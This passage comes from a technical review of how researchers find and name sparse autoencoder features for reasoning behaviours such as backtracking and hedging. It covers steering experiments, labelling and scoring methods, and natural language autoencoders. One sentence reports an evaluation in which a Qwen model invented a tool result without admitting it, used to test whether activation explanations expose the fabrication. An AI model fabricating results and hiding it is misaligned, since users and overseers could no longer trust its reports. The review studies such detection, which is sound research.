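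The researchers read the top activations of all 200 features and kept a feature if it met three conditions. The relevant concept had to be reliably present when the feature was active, the feature had to fire on varied reasoning tasks, and it had to raise or lower the probability of words that make sense for reasoning. The 46 features that passed were sorted by behaviour into uncertainty, exploration and reflection. For example, the researchers present feature 61104 as uncertainty, 25953 as exploration, and 4395 and 46691 as reflection.

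The researchers selected all 200 candidates for being active near the ten words on their list. Before they looked at any feature, they had linked the same three behaviours to words on that list ("perhaps", "alternatively" and "however"), so it is unsurprising that the surviving features are active in passages that sound uncertain, exploratory or reflective. A feature that tracked only corrections without a cue word, such as the reworded correction from 24 to 12, would have scored at or below zero, and no one would have examined it. When Ma and colleagues ranked the same dictionary by Cohen's d, many of the candidates also turned out to follow particular words.

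The researchers got a second set of names by amplifying and suppressing each feature while the model wrote, then asking GPT-4o to describe the effect. These names should be a useful check on the first set because they don't depend on top activations, but the two sets often differ. For example, GPT-4o grouped the "uncertainty" feature 61104 under conceptual depth and elaboration, and the "exploration" feature 25953 under self-correction and backtracking.

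**Steering.** The researchers added each feature's direction to the activation at every step of writing, at twice the feature's maximum strength. They first tried all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They then tested those nine, plus feature 3942, which shortened the answers, on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond, and its answers averaged about 12,400, 3,900 and 7,900 tokens respectively. For each of the seven features they report, the table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed in brackets by the change in average length in thousands of tokens.

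| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 (−1.3) | −0.2 (−0.5) | −3.5 (−1.2) |
| 4395 | +3.4 (+2.3) | +2.2 (+0.2) | +2.0 (+0.6) |
| 16441 | +6.7 (+1.6) | +1.8 (+0.2) | +4.0 (+0.4) |
| 16778 | +3.4 (+1.7) | +0.8 (+0.8) | +1.0 (+1.1) |
| 25953 | +6.7 (+0.4) | +1.0 (+0.3) | +3.0 (+0.2) |
| 46691 | +3.4 (+1.6) | +1.0 (+0.3) | +4.0 (+0.1) |
| 61104 | +13.4 (−0.4) | +1.8 (−0.3) | +3.0 (−0.4) |

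Most of these gains are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a rise of 3.4 points is one more correct answer, and the largest rise is four more correct answers. The MATH-500 gains are partly due to selection, because the researchers had picked most of these features for doing well on MATH-500. They also did not compare these features with randomly picked ones.

The steering baseline may also be a single-attempt score, in which case some of the improvement comes from voting. The steering results are majority votes over four attempts, while a separate test in the same study scores single attempts, yet the unsteered model has exactly the same accuracy on all three benchmarks in both. Ma and colleagues got no gains when they steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with any of its top three features by Cohen's d. On AIME, one feature made no difference and the other two lowered the score. All three lowered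 it on GPQA, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%.

Accuracy and length are also weak evidence of whether the names are right. If feature 61104 stands for uncertainty, amplifying it should make the model express more doubt, but nobody counted expressions of doubt. The answers became slightly shorter on all three benchmarks, though one would expect a more hesitant model to write longer ones.

In the separate test, the researchers prevented the model from writing any of the ten words, and its accuracy on AIME fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. When they banned ten random words instead, accuracy averaged 48.6%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.6%, compared with 89.4% for random words. The words clearly matter to how this model solves hard problems, but the test didn't involve any features, so it can't support the claim that any of the 46 carries a behaviour.

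**Stages of training.** The researchers also asked whether the features exist before a model is trained to reason. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, reading web text. They then continued training the autoencoder in two steps, changing the text in one and the model in the other, in either order. They counted a feature as present if some feature in the new dictionary pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

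| Model | Text | Verified features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Web text | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning traces | 4% |
| Reasoning | Web text | 0% |
| Reasoning | Traces, with the text changed first | 60% |
| Reasoning | Traces, with the model changed first | 51% |

The second row and the last two use the same text and differ only in the model, so the jump from 4% to between 51% and 60% is decent evidence that training to reason changed what the model represents, or at least the directions it uses. The third row is much weaker evidence, because a dictionary learns features only for things that occur in its training text, and web pages contain few passages that read like a reasoning trace. The reasoning model may well have the features even if the dictionary didn't learn them.

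Even with the right model and the right text, at least 40% of the 46 verified features did not reappear. The researchers suspect this happened because they continued training an old dictionary instead of starting a new one. In the run that recovered 60% of the verified features, 78% of all 200 candidates reappeared. This implies that about 83% of the candidates rejected by hand reappeared, so the features with the clearest names were less stable than the ones nobody could name.

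Other checks suggest that the candidates are not specific to one layer or model. At layer 15, 39.5% of the 200 had a close match, compared with 24% of randomly chosen features. At layer 23, 60.5% did, compared with 31%. The researchers also trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, and again took the top 200 features by ReasonScore. Some of these looked like uncertainty, exploration and reflection. The researchers used the same word list to pick candidates both times, so this result mainly confirms that two related models write in similar ways.

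### One token, one step or one passage

Both scores described so far apply to token-level features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes one activation at a time, so the sentence that corrects 24 to 12 becomes about twenty lists of feature strengths, one per token. No single list represents a whole reasoning step, such as dropping an earlier answer. Several groups have therefore changed the unit of analysis.

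*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* presents a method called RISE. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, answer 500 mathematics problems. They split its reasoning traces into sentence-level steps at line breaks and represented each step by the activation at the break. They then trained an autoencoder with only 2,048 features on these activations. They argue that a small dictionary is enough because reasoning behaviours are much less varied than language in general.

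GPT-5 then labelled each step as reflection, backtracking or other, and the researchers noted which features were strongest on each kind. The directions of the reflection and backtracking features formed two overlapping groups, which were separated much more clearly from the other features than from each other. The researchers dropped features that were strong on more than one behaviour and averaged the remaining reflection features into a single direction.

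Steering with this direction changed the number of reflection steps, and stronger steering changed it more. Without steering, the model wrote an average of 90.5 reflection steps on AIME 2025 problems. The strongest suppression reduced this to 58.6, and the strongest amplification raised it to 166.9. Directions learned on mathematics also worked on GPQA Diamond, where amplification raised the number of backtracking steps from 11.8 to 20.3 and suppression lowered it to 6.5.

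RISE can also search for a behaviour that has no labels, provided researchers can measure something related to it. As a stand-in for confidence, the researchers looked for features that make the model's next-word probabilities more concentrated. Steering with these features cut reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The search used no word list, which is an advantage over ReasonScore. However, steering also changed the wording, and steps that had often started with "Wait" or "Alternatively" now tended to start with numbers and other pieces of calculation.

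These features may well promote particular next words. The main experiments use the model's final layer, where the model uses the activation at a line break to choose the first word of the next step. A feature that raises the probability of "Wait" at that point would produce more reflection steps without representing reflection. RISE trains without labels, but it still depends on human categories because GPT-5's labels were used to choose which features went into the reflection direction.

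**Step-level autoencoders.** Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, train an autoencoder on whole reasoning steps. The encoder is a small language model that takes the earlier steps and the current one and produces a sparse list of features. The decoder takes the earlier steps and this list, and is trained to reproduce the current step word for word. Since the decoder already has the earlier steps, the list only needs to hold what the current step adds. The researchers built two versions, from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and trained them on large sets of worked mathematics solutions and on code.

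They then trained classifiers to predict properties of each step from the features, and compared the results with those from token-level features pooled over the step. The table shows the results for the Qwen version. The naive baseline uses only overall averages and frequencies from the data.

| Property of the step | Naive baseline | Pooled token features | Step-level features |
|---|---|---|---|
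| Correct, school mathematics (accuracy) | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% |
| Correct, harder mathematics (accuracy) | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% |
| Follows logically, harder mathematics (accuracy) | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% |
| Length, school mathematics (error in tokens) | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 |

The gain in predicting whether a step follows logically is the most interesting, because it concerns the step's relation to what came before. The near-perfect result for length is much less impressive, because the decoder needs the step's length to write it out. The features also predict the first word very well, but the decoder needs that too. A cue word such as "Wait" at the start of a step is new information, so the features have to include it, and conditioning on the context doesn't filter it out.

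Yang and colleagues also checked how well patterns in the text predict when each feature fires. Their best version reached an F1 score of 79 out of 100 on school mathematics, a measure that combines missed and false detections. They take this as a sign that the features are easy to interpret, but the score could also be high because many of the features follow wording.

Using these features to explain a reasoning model is also a problem, because they describe how a separate text encoder represents the steps, not the activations of the model that generated them. The training texts are mostly tidy solutions, which probably contain little backtracking or hedging.

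**Chunk-level autoencoders.** *Beyond Token Scale* averages Qwen3.5-9B-Base's own activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and compares three designs. Mean-Chunk rebuilds the average activation of the chunk, Cross-Chunk predicts the average activation of the neighbouring chunk, and Joint-Chunk does both. Predicting a neighbour is meant to favour features that follow the subject over features that follow a phrase, because two passages from one document share a subject but not their exact wording. All the dictionaries, including two token-level ones trained for comparison, had 65,536 features and used the same billion tokens of general text.

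The researchers drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and had a language model judge ten strong activations of each. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the ten shared a meaning or function and no simple surface rule explained the pattern. In the Mean-Chunk dictionary, 34.8% of the sampled features met these criteria, compared with 17.2% in the standard token-level dictionary.

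They also tested backtracking directly. A language model wrote 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and induction. For each kind, the researchers picked the feature with the largest gap between how often it was active on that kind and its highest rate on any other kind or on ordinary text. They then tested the same features on new passages, some of which contained backtracking but none of the words that usually signal it. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of these, while the features from both token-level dictionaries detected under 5%.

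This is the strongest result so far for a feature that recognizes backtracking without its cue words, but the comparison favours the chunk-level features. In rewriting the passages, the researchers removed the words on which the token-level features had fired, but they did nothing similar to the chunk-level features. On the original passages, a token-level dictionary had the best overall recall. The passages are also short texts in which someone revises a plan after meeting an obstacle, and a base model reads them. A feature that detects such stories may or may not be active when a reasoning model changes its own mind.

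Applying the method to reasoning traces would take some care. The researchers ran each chunk through the model separately, without the earlier text. If the claim that the least common multiple is 24 was in the previous chunk, the reworded correction to 12 would look like ordinary deduction, as it would to a judge that sees one step at a time. A twenty-token correction also makes up less than a third of a 64-token chunk, and because of the averaging, the feature cannot show where in the chunk the correction happened.

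*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) goes further and uses one list of features for a whole turn of a conversation. A language model judged that these features described a turn's general character more completely than token-level features did. Turn-level features suit questions about what kind of answer a model gave, but they don't help find the sentence where it backtracked.

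### With labels and without

Researchers who have labelled passages can skip much of this. They can rank token-level features by how well each separates the labelled sentences from others in the same traces, or they can compute a difference in means or train a probe, neither of which needs a dictionary. Researchers without labels need another way to find candidates, and each option has a weakness.

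| Method | With labelled passages | Without labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d on token-level features | Good first choice, with both groups from the same traces | Gives a broad list of features that differ between traces and ordinary text | Style and subject matter dominate the list, and rare behaviours rank low |
| ReasonScore | Little use, since the labels replace the word list | Quick, and needs only traces and a word list | Misses behaviour without the listed words, and penalizes features tied to one behaviour |
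| Sentence-level features (RISE) | Labels pick out features for each kind of step | Can search for features that change a measurable quantity, such as confidence | May find features that prepare the first word of the next step |
| Step-level features (Yang and colleagues) | Useful when the label concerns a step's relation to earlier ones | Groups similar steps for reading | Describes the text, not the model that wrote it |
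| Chunk-level features | Useful for behaviour that unfolds over several sentences | Best suited to open-ended discovery | Loses the exact position and, as designed, the earlier context |

Single neurons can also serve as candidate features and need no extra training. Troitskii and colleagues ranked crosscoder features by how much they contributed to the model writing "wait", so the ranking depends explicitly on that word.

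Even a good score can miss a behaviour that the dictionary has split across several features. A large dictionary might have one feature for backtracking after arithmetic, one for abandoned plans, one for misread questions and one for all other backtracking, each covering a quarter of the cases. Each would have a Cohen's d of about 0.19, compared with about 0.39 for the single perfect backtracking feature in the earlier calculation. None of the four might reach the list, although together they track the behaviour perfectly. With labels, researchers can test for this by training a probe on a few features at once and checking whether it does much better than the best single feature.

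A narrow feature can also displace a broad one, a problem called feature absorption. Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "short" that fires in place of a broader feature for words beginning with "s", because training penalizes using two features more than using one. Similarly, a dictionary with a "wait" feature might have a broader backtracking feature that fires on the other corrections but not where "wait" appears in the trace. A search around cue words would rank that broader feature near the bottom, though it would be well worth finding.

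The training text limits which features any method can find. In Nagilla and colleagues' study, an autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no feature that separated good answers from bad ones. Almost none of Galichin and colleagues' verified features appeared until the dictionary had been trained on traces from a reasoning model. A dictionary meant for hedging or backtracking should therefore be trained on many traces that contain them, preferably from the model under study. The reserved test passages should be kept out of this training too, because Nagilla and colleagues' features closely fitted the answers they were trained on.

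## Naming a feature from its top activations

Once a search has narrowed the dictionary to a list of candidates, researchers usually name each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly. They run the model over a large collection of text, record the feature's activation at every token, and sort the passages by their highest value. A person or a language model then reads the top ten or so, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description that covers them.

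*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the labelling of single neurons by having GPT-4 write each label and then score it. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, but most of the labels scored poorly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the procedure to sparse autoencoder features, with Anthropic's Claude writing the labels. EleutherAI later estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

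*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) names a feature by giving a labelling model up to ten of the feature's strongest passages, plus five from each quarter of its range of nonzero activation strengths, and asking for one sentence that describes them all. Each passage consists of the active token and up to 32 tokens before it. This is enough context to recognize a cue word, but often too little to recognize backtracking, because the step the model retracts may be hundreds of tokens earlier.

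### Ten passages and four labels

Suppose a feature's ten strongest passages all contain "Alternatively," and the feature peaks on that word every time. Three of these invented passages are:

> I could factor the quadratic. Alternatively, I could complete the square.
>
> One way is to count the even numbers first. Alternatively, count the odd ones and subtract.
>
> A recursion would solve this. Alternatively, there may be a closed formula.

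If the other seven passages are similar, four labels fit all ten equally well: the word "Alternatively", the start of a sentence, a change of method, and listing alternatives. Reading the passages more closely won't separate these labels, because in every passage the word opens a sentence, introduces a second method and adds an option to an earlier one.

Screening the labels for quality doesn't help either. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a method for generating feature labels, and uses a prompt that scores how specific a label is and gives low scores to vague ones such as "terms" or "context words". All four labels are specific, and each covers all ten passages. The prompt in *Beyond Token Scale* is stricter. It tests whether a surface rule, such as an exact word, explains at least eight of the ten passages without reference to meaning, and it would classify this feature as a surface pattern.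 That classification is cautious, but a feature that tracked enumeration would get it too if the search happened to return only passages with "Alternatively".

The labels make different predictions about passages outside the list. Each row of the table gives a label and a place where only that label predicts the feature will be active.

| Label | Further passage | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself | She typed "Alternatively" into the search box. | "Alternatively" |
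| Start of a sentence | The answer is eight. | "The" |
| Change of method | Listing them all is taking too long, so use the formula. | "use the formula" |
| Alternative enumeration | The missing digit is 3 or 7. | "or 7" |

If the feature doesn't activate there, the label is wrong or at least too broad. The first passage keeps the capital letter because many models use different tokens for "Alternatively" and "alternatively". The third describes a method the writer has given up, so under the working definitions it is a change of method but not enumeration. One passage of each kind is too few, since a feature can miss a single case for reasons unrelated to its label. A failure to activate on the fourth passage is weaker evidence than a failure on the others, because a separate feature for "or" may have absorbed the case.

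The feature may well not fire on any of the four. Bricken and colleagues found that many features respond to a particular word in a particular context, and in one of their dictionaries more than a hundred features responded mainly to "the". An accurate label here might be "'Alternatively' at the start of a sentence that offers a second method". The label "alternative enumeration" is much broader and would lead a researcher to expect the feature to fire where it does not.

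### What the strongest passages leave out

If a feature fires on 5,000 tokens in the corpus, its ten strongest passages show an unrepresentative 0.2% of its activations. Bricken and colleagues had noticed that many neurons seem to stand for one thing in their top passages but respond to several in weaker ones. So they divided each unit's range of activation strengths into 11 equal bands, and an annotator who did not know which units were neurons and which were features scored each band separately. The median band scored 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Even for features, weaker bands matched the label less consistently.

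*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature, in a model that sorts news stories, that fired most strongly on "weapons" and "bombs". At lower strengths it fired on "troops", on "threat", and on "states" in a passage about creating autonomous states. The label "weapons" would fit the strongest activations but not many of the weaker ones. Anyone using a feature to count hedges or backtracks therefore has to choose an activation threshold, and a label based on top passages only supports a high one.

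The label also depends on which texts the researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied an earlier language model from Google. They passed 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ten sentences that most activated each of a set of neurons. On text from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that open with a date. On novels, its top sentences were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list looked convincing alone, but the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

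The researchers trace this partly to the geometry of the model's activations. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction are therefore a cluster of similar ones, and the cluster differs between collections. In line with this, random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences.

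Those were neurons in a model that represented each sentence with a single activation, and researchers train sparse autoencoders partly to get units that are less mixed. But the risk remains for features labeled only from reasoning traces. The "Alternatively," feature might have different top passages in contracts or recipes, so its label should either cover those too or state that it applies only to reasoning traces.

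Some lists of top tokens are hard to interpret. An informal analysis of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 32 school mathematics problems found two examples. For some features, the strongest tokens were the special markers that open the text and the user's turn, which appear in every conversation. Leaving out the prompt removed these markers, and several features then had top tokens typical of reasoning. But one feature ranked among the strongest in all 32 answers, and its top tokens had no visible connection to each other. A labelling model will usually give a label even for a list like this, so its prompt should allow it to answer that no rule fits, as the prompt in *Beyond Token Scale* does.

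Top activations also cannot show what a feature misses. Bricken and colleagues found that larger dictionaries split a concept into more features. Base64, a way of encoding data as text, had one feature in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. Similarly, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing split into narrower ones, including one for "the" in writing about machine learning, which favoured next words such as "dataset" and "classifier". If a dictionary split alternative enumeration by subject, the top passages for the geometry feature would all show enumeration, and the label "alternative enumeration" would fit them even though the feature covered only a fraction of cases. Absorption leaves gaps that are just as hard to see. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a feature that seems to track cities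 in the United States but fails to fire on New York and Detroit, which have features of their own. Its top passages would all mention American cities, without revealing the exceptions.

### Feature hedging is not hedging

"Feature hedging" in that paper's title refers to a training fault in sparse autoencoders, not to expressions of doubt such as "probably". It occurs when a dictionary has too few features to give each property its own, and two of the properties tend to occur together. The autoencoder can then lower its reconstruction error by mixing some of one property into the feature for the other.

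One of Chanin and colleagues' toy models shows why. Suppose an autoencoder has a single feature and uses the same direction to read activations and to rebuild them. The activations contain two perpendicular directions of length 1, imagined here as doubtful wording and listing options. Out of 100 activations, 30 contain doubt alone, 10 contain both and 60 contain neither. A feature that points only along doubt rebuilds the 30 exactly but misses the listing part of the 10, for a total squared error of 10. A feature with about 0.3 parts of listing for each part of doubt reduces the total to about 7, so training leads to the mixture. The researchers found that the sparsity penalty did not change which mixture was best.

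This fault also makes top activations misleading. The mixed feature has a strength of about 1.25 where doubt appears with a list of options and about 0.96 where doubt appears alone. The ten strongest passages would therefore all contain both, and the label would probably mention both, even though doubt appears alone in three quarters of the places where the feature fires.

The fault was much worse in Gemma-2-2B dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536, the largest size tested. The RISE dictionary has only 2,048 sentence-level features, so it could be prone to the same mixing, though it covers a much narrower range of text.

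### What a feature responds to and what it promotes

Even an accurate description of when a feature fires leaves out the feature's effect on the rest of the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and its top passages would look the same either way.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared labels from top activations with labels from two methods that look at a feature's effect on the output. The cheaper method projects the feature's direction $v$ onto the vocabulary:

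$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for each token, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step before it. The tokens with the highest and lowest values in $w$ are those the feature would raise or lower most if it acted on the output directly. A language model reads the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens and writes a label. The other method amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts, and gives the labelling model the tokens whose scores changed most.

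The researchers then tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model containing it wrote text, did the same with each of two random features, and asked a judge which of the three sets of text matched the label, so a judge that guessed would be right a third of the time.

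Labels from top activations generally did better on the input test than labels from vocabulary projection or amplification. On neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.6% of labels from top activations passed, compared with 71.2% for vocabulary projection and 74% for amplification. The order was generally reversed on the output test, and the gaps were often large on both tests. Labels that combined all three sources usually did best on both.

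The two kinds of label can also complement each other. One feature fired mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, and amplifying it produced words about war. Together these suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared labels from top activations and from vocabulary projection for 100 features of Gemma 2 whose labels had both passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features and described different aspects that made sense together for 23%. For another 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and for 13% the two had no clear relation. The share of mismatches among all features is probably higher, since the selection left out features with a label that failed a test.

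Output labels also help with features that have no top activations. In some Gemma 2 dictionaries, up to 29% of features appeared dead because they never fired on the texts used to label them. The researchers sampled 1,850 such features and built prompts from the words that each one promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the features trained on the main activations between layers, but only 9% of those trained on the output of one part of a layer.

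For the "Alternatively," feature, the projection might show that it promotes a comma, "we could", or nothing in particular. The method can only describe effects on particular words, and it works less well in early layers. It will often be uninformative in the middle layers too, where most features probably align with no single word. Labels based on how the text changes when the feature is amplified are more direct evidence there, but they need a separate check that the change matches the behaviour in the name. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that even the most confident labels had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts in their labels.

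### Readable features from random networks

A good label doesn't show that the model has learned the concept in it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the labels to judge where the features fired on other examples. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels did about as well for random models as for trained ones. The labels did no better than chance in a control that gave the model fresh random numbers for each occurrence of a word.

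Single-word features help to explain the result. In a random network, each word still enters as its own fixed vector, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for a feature to recognize the word. Features from random models mostly fired on one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A label such as "fires on 'the'" can therefore be true of a random network, so its accuracy is not evidence of what a network has learned. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control on a one-layer model and also found many single-word features, but they could not make sense of the remaining features and concluded that training adds structure. The two results are compatible because automatic scores give full credit to single-word features.

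In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the model, fixing them at random values or holding them close to those values. Five of the six researchers had also worked on the study that named 46 reasoning features. The partly random autoencoders' features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after full training. The group also tested four standard designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, almost entirely the most frequent ones. Backtracking is rare in reasoning traces, so an autoencoder could easily have readable features around the word "wait" and none for the behaviour.

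Given these results, a high score for the label "the word itself" is the least informative outcome for the "Alternatively," feature, because a randomized network would probably have the same feature. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every score with one from a randomized network and measuring how many different tokens a feature responds to.

### Having a model describe the activation

A newer approach does without lists of passages. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models at Anthropic to turn a single activation into a few paragraphs of English. A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse one, except that the code in the middle is text instead of a list of feature strengths. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation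 $x$ in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $x$, reads the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - R(z)\rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim V(x)$$

Here $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word, so training starts with examples. The researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would use at each point to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the activations from the lists. After this stage, the pair accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations.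 Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for writing text from which the reconstructor could rebuild the activation more accurately, which raised the figure to 60–80%.

The explanations were useful in practice. For example, they suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was answering some English prompts in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not. But the researchers note that the training objective does not require an explanation to be related to the activation's meaning.

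As an extreme example, suppose the verbalizer writes "a poem about the sea" whenever the model is correcting a mistake and "a recipe for soup" whenever it is listing options. The reconstructor can learn which text goes with which activation and rebuild both activations perfectly, so the error is zero even though both descriptions are false. The starting examples make such a code unlikely, but training still only rewards making activations distinguishable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) mainly argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

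*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system. Chalnev's explanations were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple probes classified the same activations better than the explanations did, and Chalnev concluded that the 95.7% result mostly confirmed that the cycle from activation to explanation and back worked.

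Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured false claims directly, by extracting checkable claims from explanations and comparing them with the text the model had been reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation mentioned a specific chronicle that the text did not contain. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so reconstruction is a weak check on any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant while reconstruction improved.

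These checks cover only claims about the input text. A name like "backtracking" implies that the model is reconsidering its answer, which can't be checked against that text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) creates situations where the hidden fact is known. The researchers gave a Qwen model clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, kept the runs in which it invented a result without admitting it, and checked whether the explanations described the result as fake. The outcome varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

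Interventions give some support to the explanations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the explanation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, edited related words to match, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they steered the model with the difference between the two activations, it switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

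For cue words, the main risk is that the verbalizer fills in what usually follows. It is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer more than the activation contains. At "Alternatively," it might write that the model is considering a second method when the activation contains little more than the word. The sentence about the search box also tests for this, because an explanation that mentions a second method there would describe the word's usual use rather than the passage.

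## Scoring a name on text it was not written from

A label that fits ten passages may not fit the thousands of others on which the feature fires. To test it, researchers give the label to a language model, usually called the scorer, and check whether the model can work out where the feature fires in new passages. The standard tests differ in what the scorer has to predict.

### Detection, fuzzing, simulation and generation

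In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed detection and fuzzing to replace an older test that takes more compute. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides whether the feature fires somewhere in each one. The paper's test used 100 passages where the feature fires and 100 where it doesn't. Given the label "the word 'Alternatively'", the scorer should accept "Alternatively, count the odd ones and subtract" and reject a line from a recipe. The score is the share of correct decisions, so random guessing gets about 50%.

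Fuzzing tests whether the label picks out the right tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are correct. For the "Alternatively," feature, a correct mark would be on that word and a wrong one might be on "odd". The version EleutherAI described in July 2024 used 70 passages per feature, 50 with correct marks and 20 with marks on tokens where the feature did not fire. A label that names the right word but leaves out its context can score better on fuzzing than on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

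Simulation is the older test, which OpenAI's researchers used on GPT-2 neurons in 2023. The scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Suppose the real strengths on five tokens are 6, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the scorer predicts 8, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.94, because the scorer found the main peak and missed only a weak one.

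In generation, also called input synthesis, a language model writes new passages that should activate the feature according to its label. Researchers then run the passages through the model under study and count how many activate the feature. When EleutherAI requested ten passages for each of 300 labels, a significant fraction of the labels yielded no text that activated the feature. The cause may have been the writing model, or the labels may have left out context that the features need.

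Paulo and colleagues estimated that using Llama 70B to score 100,000 features on 100 passages each would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted 700 passages. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the cheaper tests agreed with people about as well as simulation did, or better. However, the passages were only 32 tokens long, and they expected features that depend on longer contexts to score badly. A scorer could therefore reject a correct "backtracking" label because the reopened step lies outside the passage.

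### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Two measures capture these faults:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{passages that fit the label and fire the feature}}{\text{passages that fit the label}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{passages that fit the label and fire the feature}}{\text{passages that fire the feature}}$$

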